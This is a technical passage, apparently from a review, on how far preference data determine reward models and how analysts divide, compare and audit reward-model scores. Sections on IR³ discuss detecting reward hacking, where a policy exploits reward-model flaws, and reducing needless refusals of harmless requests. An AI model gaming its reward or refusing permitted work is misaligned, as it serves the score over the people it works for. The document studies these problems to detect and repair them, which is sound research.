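Inferring a reward from a trained policy makes poor coverage worse, because the analyst sees only the responses the policies produce. The converse half of Beigi and colleagues' proof requires two rewards to agree on "all possible contrastive sets", but their method samples responses only from the policy before and after RLHF. If both policies almost never produce a certain kind of response, the samples contain no evidence about its reward. If only the baseline produces it, every comparison involving it has the same outcome, and the best-fitting reward difference is infinite.

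Their results also fit a coverage explanation, in which further samples from the same two policies mostly repeat contrasts that the network has already learned. Pairwise accuracy rose from 80.2% with 5,000 pairs to 87.8% with 50,000, then only to 88.1% with 100,000. If both responses in each pair share a prompt, free prompt offsets cannot explain this plateau, though they could explain why the correlation stopped improving.

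This matters most when a developer trains a new policy on the reconstructed reward, because the policy may start writing responses that neither original policy wrote. In one setting with a known gold reward, Beigi and colleagues' best repaired policy scored 4.38, against 3.52 for the policy trained on the flawed reward. The reconstruction was therefore good enough to train a better policy in that case, where a KL penalty kept the new policy near the old one.

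### Estimating the remaining ambiguity

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. The distribution should stay wide where the data provide little information. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models trained to avoid toxic text. It assumed a reward θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed vector of features of the output o, and started from a normal distribution over θ centred on zero. It then updated this distribution with pairs of outputs from the trained and untrained models, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed scale. Because the reward does not depend on the prompt, this assumption rules out prompt offsets before any data are used.

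Bou and colleagues processed the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's distribution over the weights. They measured the distribution's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with five. Pairwise accuracy was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

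The fall of 701 is modest because it is spread over the model's 2,048 features, so the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer however the evidence is grouped, so the fall must reflect either more data or the approximation, which had five times as many optimisation steps. Bou and colleagues also report −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B and conclude that larger models make the reward more identifiable. But that model has 4,096 features, so if both models started from the same distribution, its weights are on average less certain than the smaller model's.

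The approximation can also hide the ambiguity it should reveal, because it treats the weights as independent. In the example with errors and length, suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and annotators make 665 of the original comparisons. These comparisons don't constrain the sum of the weights, so its standard deviation should stay at 1.41. The approximation gives about 0.14, which would imply near certainty about the new pair on which the two models disagree.

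The variance of the inferred reward correlated at 0.989 with an output's distance from the training data. A high correlation is expected, because with a linear reward and standardised features, the variance grows with the squared size of the features almost by construction. The variance can still be used to flag unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, it separated the affected outputs from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier.

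Their most useful result comes from training policies on the inferred rewards. The policy trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. More evidence can turn an exploitable reward into a usable one, at least for a simple goal and continuations of about 20 tokens.

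### What more data can repair

New comparisons help most when they vary something that the old ones left fixed. In the errors-and-length example, thousands more pairs like the original ones would still leave the sum of the weights uncertain. Fifty comparisons between a long answer with an error and a short correct one would cut the sum's standard deviation from 1.41 to about 0.35. Similarly, a developer who trains a policy for high reward should collect comparisons of the policy's current responses, because old pairs become less relevant as the policy changes.

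No finite dataset can cover every response, so part of any reward model's behaviour comes from its architecture and pretraining. Training reward models from different base models on the same comparisons can show where this matters. If the models give different values for the difference in reward between two responses, the data did not determine that difference in practice.

Agreement among reward models is limited evidence that their scores are correct. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds made training more robust, but sometimes all the models in an ensemble made the same error. Policies trained on these ensembles still wrote summaries that were too long when the reward measured quality and too short when it measured factual accuracy.

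## Whether one score can be divided among tokens, components and features

Suppose preference data determine that response A scores 1.5 higher than response B. To explain the difference, many methods divide each score into parts that add up to it, with one part for each token, each layer of the network or each learned feature. The data constrain only the sum of these parts, and the division depends on a convention or on the particular network.

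### Moving credit between tokens

Suppose a response's score is the sum of a reward for each token, which may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Potential shaping moves reward from one token to another. Choose any number Φ(s) for each partial response s, and set Φ to zero for complete responses. If a token extends the text from s to s′, its new reward is

r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole response, every intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(prompt) remains. This is a prompt offset, so it doesn't change the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt.

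For example, let A be "Take 5 mg" and B be "Take 50 mg", with three tokens each and the scores from Model 1.

| | Division 1 | Division 2 | All on the last token | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" in both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "5" in A | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "mg" in A | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| "50" in B | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.18 |
| "mg" in B | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Total for A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
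| Total for B | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.18 |
| A minus B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Setting Φ to −2 after "Take 5" and to 1 after "Take 50" turns Division 1 into Division 2. Division 1 rewards the correct dose and penalises the wrong one, while Division 2 does the opposite. Both predict that people prefer A with probability 0.818.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 3.9) that logistic comparisons of complete behaviours determine the reward for each step only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to steps that can never occur. In their setting, Φ must have the same value at every starting point, but with ordinary preference data it can differ from prompt to prompt.

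Comparisons of fragments would determine more of the reward. By their Theorem 3.8, if people compared fragments of every length, including single steps, their choices would determine the reward for every possible step. For language models, annotators would have to compare fragments such as "Take 5" and "Take 50", or one token with nothing, and judge only the reward earned so far. But someone reading an unfinished answer is more likely to judge how it will probably end.

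### Conventions for token rewards

Developers have to choose a division before they can train a policy token by token. Standard RLHF gives the whole score to the last token and nothing to the others. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that this makes training noisy, because one number influences the updates for all tokens and barely distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. *RED* (2024) instead spreads the score over the tokens. Its token rewards add up to the usual score, except for an offset that depends only on the prompt (the score of the empty response).

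Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng and colleagues (1999). A developer can therefore choose whichever division trains best. But an analyst who reads token rewards as an explanation can't choose so freely, because different divisions give different explanations.

DPO also chooses a division, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed. It gives each token the reward

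β log(π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)).

Under their Theorem 1, every class of equivalent token rewards has a member of this form. It equals the original token reward plus the change in V\*, the best value of the training objective that a policy can still achieve from that point, so a token also gets credit for raising that value.

The last column of the table applies this rule with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that always writes "Take", picks each dose with equal probability, and then writes "mg". The trained policy differs from the reference only in its choice of dose, so the dose receives all the credit. This division of credit matches most people's intuition, but it depends on DPO's formula and the reference policy as well as on people's preferences.

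Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the rule with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, the token rewards changed at the erroneous words and stayed almost the same at most others. The model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries, so this is encouraging evidence that DPO's convention can locate errors. However, the result is qualitative and comes from a few examples, and the researchers call for a larger study.

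### Adding up the parts of a network

The parts of the network offer another way to divide the score. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds a vector to a running total, and the linear head reads the final total h. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, multiplies each of these vectors by the head's weights w:

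w · h = w · (token embedding) + Σ over layers (w · attention output + w · MLP output).

Adding the head's bias gives the score. A network with 32 layers thus has 65 contributions. (Many networks also rescale h to a standard size before the head. The sum is still exact if the analyst rescales every contribution by the same factor.)

These contributions are facts about one network, but other networks can produce the same scores in different ways. Suppose each correct fact in a response raises its score by 3 points. One network might add 2 points in layer 10 and 1 in layer 20, while another adds 1 in layer 10 and 2 in layer 20. Both networks give every possible text the same score, so even unlimited ratings could not distinguish them.

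Subtracting the contributions for two responses to the same prompt solves part of the problem. If layer 10 also adds an amount that depends only on the prompt, the subtraction removes that amount from layer 10's share of the difference. But if one response has one more correct fact than the other, one network still splits the score difference of 3 into 2 and 1, while the other splits it into 1 and 2.

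### When contributions and causes disagree

Even if an analyst only wants to know which parts of one particular network matter, the size of a part's contribution can be a poor guide. Nadaf studied two published reward models, ArmoRM and one from the Skywork series, using about 695 RewardBench response pairs per model. The last MLP sublayer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the helpfulness, safety and correctness categories.

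Nadaf then measured causal effects by activation patching, which involves running the network on the preferred response, replacing one sublayer's output with its output for the other response, and recording how much the score changes. If contributions reflected causal importance, sublayers with large contributions should have large patching effects. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

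Each average correlation comes from only three pairs, not the full 695. Patching all 64 sublayers took about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for one pair in each of the three categories. The individual correlations were −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067 for Skywork and −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075 for ArmoRM. None is strongly positive, which is a good reason not to treat contributions as causes, but the averages are too uncertain to show that the relationship is generally negative.

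On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs directly contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 to the score, while patching had its largest effects, 30.31 and 11.53, at the first two MLPs. It is not surprising that the two measures disagree, because a late layer writes almost directly into the score, while an early layer contributes little directly but has its output read by every later layer.

The patching effects also have problems. The largest is nearly five times the average score gap for helpfulness pairs, which was 6.4. Patching copies activations position by position between responses whose words don't line up, so it can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Nadaf also decomposes a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 internal scores, but ArmoRM weights them differently for each prompt, so the contributions don't add up to the score it returns.

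### Features that depend on the random seed

Layers are hard to interpret, so many researchers divide the hidden state into features instead. A sparse autoencoder approximates the hidden state as

h ≈ Σ f_i · d_i + constant,

where f_i measures how active feature i is and d_i is the direction it represents. Multiplying by the head's weights gives each feature a contribution of f_i · (w · d_i). With a good autoencoder, these contributions and a constant add up almost exactly to the score.

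The same hidden state can have several such descriptions. One autoencoder might have separate features for verbosity and caveats, contributing 1.0 and 0.5 to a score, while another might have a single feature for long, cautious answers, contributing 1.5. If verbosity and caveats always appear together in the same proportion, the two descriptions are equally accurate, and the reward model provides no basis for choosing between them.

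Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active features, depended more on the seed than an older type did.

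The features that change from seed to seed may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. They also tended to lie in the same region of activation space across seeds. The combined contribution of a group of related features may therefore be more reproducible than that of any one feature. None of this work used reward models, so it is worth repeating on them.

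Features can still lead to claims that a researcher can test on text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* studies a reward model built on GPT-J, an early open language model. The researchers used gradients to shortlist 300 of the 32,000 features in a layer, then removed each one and measured the change in score. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, because the feature was not active there.

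They also found features for polite phrases, and showed that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. This result compares the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't depend on how an autoencoder divides the score. They used the features to choose the edit, but the features did not fully explain its effect, since removing them usually closed only part of the score gap between the edited and original answers.

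### IR³'s scorecard

Beigi and colleagues build a feature scorecard of this kind to find reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They train a TopK autoencoder on the last hidden state of the reconstructed reward network, which gives

R(x, y) ≈ Σ ω_i · f_i(x, y) + C,

where ω_i is the fixed weight of feature i and C is a constant. Their Corollary A.2 covers reward differences, but not the individual terms of this sum. The behaviour they learn from does not determine C either, which includes the head's bias. Because C is the same for every prompt, any offset that varies between prompts has to enter through the features.

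Beigi and colleagues then look for the features responsible for hacking. For each feature, they take its average contribution over a set of known hacked responses, subtract its average contribution over a general population of responses, and divide by the standard deviation in that population. They flag the feature if this hacking index exceeds 2 and its average contribution to hacked responses is positive.

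This index compares responses to different prompts, so a prompt offset can change the result. Suppose a feature equals 1 on medical prompts and 0 on all others, and 90% of the hacked responses but only 10% of the population answer medical prompts. If the feature's weight is 0.5, its average contribution is 0.45 among hacked responses and 0.05 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The index is then 2.7, so the feature is flagged. If the weight is −0.5, the index is −2.7 and the feature is not flagged. As with the medicine entry in the earlier example, both weights fit the data equally well.

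The permutation test that Beigi and colleagues use to check significance would not catch this error. It compares the hacked responses with random samples from the same population, and those samples would also contain few medical prompts.

Beigi and colleagues then split the score into a clean part and a hacking part. The hacking part is the sum of the flagged features' contributions and C, and they use its absolute value to detect hacked responses. Flagged features always contribute zero or more, so taking the absolute value changes nothing if C is positive, but a negative C can reverse how responses are ranked. For example, if the flagged features contribute 3 to a hacked response and 1 to an ordinary one, the detection scores are 3 and 1 when C is 0, but 0 and 2 when C is −3.

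The same constant, C, affects two of the four methods for repairing a policy. One of them caps the average hacking part, typically at 10–20% of its original value. Suppose the flagged features originally contribute 2 on average and the cap is 10%. If C is 0, their contribution must fall to 0.2. If C is 3, the original average is 5 and the cap is 0.5, so their contribution would have to fall to −2.5, which is impossible.

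The other is distillation, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of 16 responses to each prompt. It applies the zero cutoff mentioned earlier to an adjusted reward, which is the clean part minus the hacking part. A response with 1.0 from clean features and 0.4 from flagged ones passes if C is 0 but fails if C is 1.

The table shows which steps can give a different result when C or a prompt offset changes. In every row after the first, the set of flagged features is taken as given.

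| Step | Changing C | Changing a prompt offset |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging features by the hacking index | Same result | Can differ |
| Detecting hacked responses | Can differ | Can differ |
| Optimal policy for the clean or adjusted reward | Same result | Same result |
| Ceiling on the average hacking part | Can differ | Can differ |
| Choosing the best of 16 responses | Same result | Same result |
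| Requiring an adjusted reward of at least zero | Can differ | Can differ |

Matching prompts would remove these problems. To flag features, one could compare each hacked response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and average the differences in each feature's contribution. The medical feature would then score zero whatever its weight. To detect hacking, one could take the hacking part of a response's score and subtract the average hacking part of several baseline responses to the same prompt. C would cancel, and the absolute value would be unnecessary. The filter could require a response to score above the baseline average instead of above zero.

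Beigi and colleagues sample four baseline responses for each prompt, so much of the data needed for a matched comparison already exists. The main drawback is that the comparison would miss any hacking that the baseline policy also does. Matching also would not make the features independent of the autoencoder's random seed.

### How well the scorecard works

These problems are possible, but the published results suggest that they did not ruin the method in the cases tested. The table gives the AUROC for each type of hacking. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so chance is 0.5.

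| Type of hacking | Original reward score | Simple rule | IR³'s hacking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The scorecard clearly outperforms both alternatives, but unlike them, it uses labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to detect. A classifier trained on the same examples and hidden states would be a stronger comparison. If the hacked and ordinary responses answered different kinds of prompts, features that respond to topic could have raised the AUROC.

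The feature labels need a similar check. For excessive length, Beigi and colleagues flagged 22 features and grouped them under verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. GPT-4o wrote the labels from the passages that activated each feature most, but all those passages came from hacked responses. GPT-4o could easily give a feature for medical topics a label about verbosity if the feature was active in long medical answers.

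The repaired policies provide better evidence, because their behaviour can be measured without the scorecard. Training on the adjusted reward cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Some of the flagged features must therefore have encouraged needless refusals. Once the features have been chosen, this training is also one of the steps that neither C nor prompt offsets affect.

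### Labelled heads

A developer can avoid searching for features by building a reward model from parts that are named from the start. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with ArmoRM, which has 19 linear heads with labels such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. Each head is fitted to ratings of single responses. A small network called a gate uses the prompt to assign each head a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the heads' outputs.

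The ratings set the level of each head's score, but Wang and colleagues train the gate on comparisons, which may not determine the weights it assigns to the heads. Suppose the helpfulness and correctness heads both favour A over B by 0.3. Any division of the weight between them gives a difference of 0.3, so people's choice of A doesn't show which quality they cared about. This is likely to be common in ArmoRM, because Wang and colleagues deliberately kept similar objectives from different datasets as separate heads.

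The ArmoRM paper motivates its design with a score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length, which would reveal a bias towards long answers. Such percentages depend on where the rating scale starts. ArmoRM's ratings run from 0 to 1. If the helpfulness head gives 0.8, the verbosity head gives 0.6 and the weights are equal, helpfulness accounts for 57% of the score. If the ratings ran from −0.5 to 0.5 instead, the heads would give 0.3 and 0.1, and helpfulness would account for 75%, although every comparison between responses would come out the same.

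*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) replaces the gate with a plain average of five labelled scores, so each score contributes exactly one fifth of its value. Fixing the weights in advance removes the doubt about them, but the contributions still depend on where the scale's zero is set, and a score may not measure the quality it is labelled with.

The labels on ArmoRM's heads may not fully describe what the heads measure. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so a head labelled "honesty" might partly have measured length. To correct this, they subtracted from each head's score a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to make the correlation zero across a reference dataset. That dataset mixes responses to many prompts, so a correlation could remain among responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry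 model on which it was built, but RewardBench tests the combined score, not the individual heads.

Nadaf's analysis suggests that ArmoRM separates qualities better than Skywork, a conventional reward model, but not completely. For each of four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), Nadaf listed the ten sublayers that contributed most. The lists for different qualities overlapped by 82–100% in Skywork and by 43–67% in ArmoRM. But the directions representing the four qualities in ArmoRM's hidden states had cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.95, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones.

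Neither result shows whether a particular label is accurate. To test the helpfulness head, for example, one could take pairs of responses to the same prompt that people rated differently for helpfulness but about equally for everything else. The head should score the more helpful response higher, and should do so more reliably than the heads for safety or honesty. Ordinary preference pairs are less suitable for this test because the preferred response is often better in several ways at once. How well a head predicts people's overall choice therefore doesn't show whether it measures the quality it is named for.

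## Interpreting a reward model through comparisons

An auditor can learn a lot about a reward model without dividing its score into parts. One way is to edit a response, for example by replacing a single token, then score both versions under the same prompt and subtract. Preference data can in principle determine this reward difference.

### Rewriting a response twice

Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses in a dataset can give a wrong estimate of how much a reward model favours positive sentiment. This can happen if the two groups answer different prompts. If 80% of the positive responses but only 20% of the negative ones answer prompts with an offset of 1 rather than 0, the offset adds 0.6 to the estimated effect. The estimate will also be wrong if, for example, the negative responses contain more typos and the model penalises typos.

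Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, instead define the effect of an attribute as the average of

r(x, y with the attribute) − r(x, y without it),

where the two responses are otherwise identical. Such pairs rarely exist, so the researchers ask GPT-4o to create them. It often makes other changes too, such as correcting typos, and for this reason RATE rewrites every response twice:

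1. GPT-4o rewrites the response to reverse the attribute, for example from positive to negative.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to restore the attribute.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites under the original prompt, and the auditor averages the differences over the dataset.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not affect its score. A review full of typos began with "It" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", the second began with "It" again, and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while simpler methods gave increasingly negative estimates.

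Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's average converges to the true effect, assuming that GPT-4o's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the scale of the scores, since effects that add in r generally do not add in r³ + r.

On published reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of these models, NCSOFT, was built to correct biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. The RATE estimates suggest that it reduced these biases less than the averages implied, and that it may have introduced a penalty for complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. Rewriting 25,000 reviews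 twice for their method costs only about $60.

### Editing until the preference flips

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) explains a reward model's preference between two responses by editing them. GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness or verbosity. It then edits around those words to make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring one better. The paper calls an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the order of the two scores, and a semifactual if it does not. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that its edits reverse.

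On two dialogue datasets, the method found edits to both responses that reversed the reward model's ranking in 69% and 80% of comparisons, while two simpler ways of generating edits did so in at most 26%. On HelpSteer2, which has longer responses, the method succeeded in only 33% of comparisons.

The flip rates also passed a check against the models' training data. Only one of the three reward models tested had trained on comparisons about harmlessness, and it was the most sensitive to edits that made a good response harmful. The edits also exposed some odd behaviour. For example, adding disrespectful language to a response that declined to help with betting on dog fights raised its score.

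Whether an edit flips a comparison depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the flip rate unchanged. But the flip rate also depends on how far apart the scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 reverses a lead of 0.5 but not one of 1.5, so a low flip rate can mean that the attribute has little effect or that the original gaps were large. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises surface features such as formatting in the preferred response and records the change in the gap as well as whether the comparison flips. The other response's score cancels out of this change, leaving the difference between the scores of the original and edited versions.

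In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose explanations that pass tests based on such edits. Each explanation names a behaviour. Adding that behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. On FsfairX, 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both tests, compared with 21% for Jiang and colleagues' method.

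Requiring both tests partly protects against the typo problem, because a rewriter that improves every text makes the first test easier to pass but the second harder. Each test still relies on a single rewrite, so rewriting twice could change the results. More than half of the explanations failed at least one test, which is a good reason not to trust a plausible explanation until someone has tried the edit.

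### Scoring every one-token response

Attribute-based methods can miss preferences that nobody thought to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoid having to choose attributes. They give a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", score every token in the model's vocabulary as a response, and sort the results. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma.

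They did this for ten open reward models. "LOVE" ranked highest in a small Gemma-based model and "freedom" in a Llama-based model from the same developer, which fits the inherited value biases described earlier. The lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the first model and fragments of computer code in the second. Both models also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom, perhaps because these words appear disproportionately often in rejected training responses.

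The models' average scores for the same prompt ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. These averages don't show which model values the words more, so Christian and colleagues compared rankings. They also ranked 7,530 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million pairwise choices. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between models. The visitors are not a representative sample, but the models have something in common that these visitors' choices do not explain.

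The rankings within one prompt do not depend on offsets. But annotators rarely if ever compare a fragment such as ".assertFalse" with "love", so the fragment's exact rank mainly reflects the network rather than the preference data.

Comparing scores between prompts needs more care. Christian and colleagues also used a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, and found that its best responses generally scored lower than the best responses to the positive prompts. A prompt offset could create or remove that difference. An auditor can instead score the same two responses under both prompts and check whether the gap between them changes. If "love" scores 5 points higher than "war" under one prompt and 2 points lower under the other, the gap changes by 7, regardless of either prompt's offset.

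### Raw gaps in two models

Two models' scores can differ in scale as well as offset, so removing offsets is not enough to compare them. Nadaf found that the average score gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4 for a Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM (using the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads).

The two models chose the right response on 93.5% and 94.2% of a set of diagnostic pairs, though the first had a score gap of 6.4 and the second a gap of 0.08. The factor of 80 between the gaps reflects the units of the scores. Putting the gaps directly into the Bradley–Terry formula gives preference probabilities of 0.998 and 0.52, which would make the first model seem almost certain and the second almost indifferent.

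Ratios within each model are easier to compare. The average gap for correctness pairs was 0.7 times the gap for helpfulness pairs in the Skywork model, but only about a quarter of it in ArmoRM. This difference is real, but its size is imprecise because the ArmoRM figures are small and rounded.

Another remedy is to divide by a standard deviation, as Razin and colleagues do when they compare the margins of different reward models. If the standard deviation covers scores for many prompts, it depends on the prompts' offsets, and so does the result. In the four-response example, A leads B by 1.5 in both models, but the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.55 in Model 1 and 1.50 in Model 2, so the standardised gaps are 2.7 and 1.0. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) standardises rewards within each training batch, which has the same problem if the batch mixes prompts. Subtracting each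 prompt's average before computing the standard deviation removes the offsets and gives a standardised gap of 2.8 for both models.

### Distances that ignore offset and scale

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turned this idea into a distance between reward functions called EPIC. They work with agents that take an action a in a state s and arrive in a new state s′. The first step converts each reward function R into a standard form,

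R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ discounts future rewards and the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping have the same standard form. If a whole response counts as one action and nothing follows it, γ can be zero, and the formula reduces to

r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

which is the score minus the prompt's average. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardised scores, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition, and does not depend on scale.

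Models 1 and 2 have identical centred scores, so the distance between them is 0. Without centring, their correlation of 0.18 would give a distance of 0.64. Gleave and colleagues prove that shaping can push a correlation pooled over different starting points towards either extreme. In one of their tests, the pooled method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

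Centring is useful for studying what two models learned from comparisons, but not for every use of a reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used judges to select responses from a pool covering many prompts, and found that centring lowered the selected responses' ratings even for two Claude models, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

EPIC's standard form samples actions independently of the state. Applied literally to text, it would score each prompt paired with answers to other prompts. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. For reward models, sampling several real responses to each prompt avoids the most severe form of this problem, and each prompt's offset still cancels.

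A small distance is reassuring only for responses like those in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward except near a single rarely visited place, where it was higher. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's behaviour and 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage performed badly. An auditor should therefore include responses from policies trained on the reward models, since training pushes those policies towards responses that score highly.

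Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance puts each reward function in a standard form, divides it by a measure of its size, and then measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. If the second function ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1, the loss under the first function from switching from π1 to π2 is at most

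constant × (range of values that policies can achieve) × distance.

The worst-case loss also has a matching lower bound, so a large distance always means that some switch would cause a large loss. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Much of this advantage probably comes from how STARC handles random transitions between states, which have no counterpart when a whole response counts as one step.

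Sampling noise can inflate these distances. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 between a reward and its negative. An auditor should therefore measure the distance between a model and a copy with random offsets before interpreting any other figure.

Two reward models at zero distance can still train different policies, because these distances ignore scale, and doubling the scores while holding β fixed changes the optimal policy.

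### Choosing the most readable version

If many reward functions are equivalent, an auditor can examine the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for it among the functions that differ from a learned reward by potential shaping. One version of their method minimises the average size of the rewards, so that most are close to zero. Another minimises the change from one step to the next, so that the reward varies smoothly.

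In small grid worlds, this method recovered a single reward at the goal from reward functions that shaping had made unreadable. Rewards learned from simulated preference comparisons in the same worlds were still noisy after the method was applied. Jenner and Gleave infer that the learned rewards contained real errors, because the method could have removed the noise if it came only from shaping.

The simplest version may not be unique. In the earlier example, "Take 5 mg" scores 1.5 higher than "Take 50 mg". One of the sparsest descriptions gives 1.5 to "5" and zero to every other token, and another gives −1.5 to "50" and zero to the rest. They predict the same choices, but the first appears to reward the right dose and the second to punish the wrong one. Being easy to read is a good reason to display one version, but it isn't evidence that people reason that way.

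### An audit of length

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model rewards length. The auditor has two responses to each of three prompts, and two reward models, Model 3 and Model 4, that fit the preference data equally well. Model 4 gives each response the same score as Model 3, plus 0 for responses to the first prompt, 3 for the second and 6 for the third.

| Prompt | Words | Model 3 | Model 4 |
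|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Write an email | 200 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Give a recipe | 300 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Give a recipe | 400 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Explain a contract | 500 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Explain a contract | 600 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

A regression on all six responses gives opposite results for the two models. To get the within-prompt estimate, the auditor subtracts each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line.

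| Change in score per 100 words | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All responses pooled | −0.40 | +0.97 |
| Between prompt averages | −0.49 | +1.01 |
| Within prompts | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two. The weight on the within-prompt slope is the share of length variance that lies within prompts. That share is only 8.6% here, so the offsets largely determine the pooled slope.

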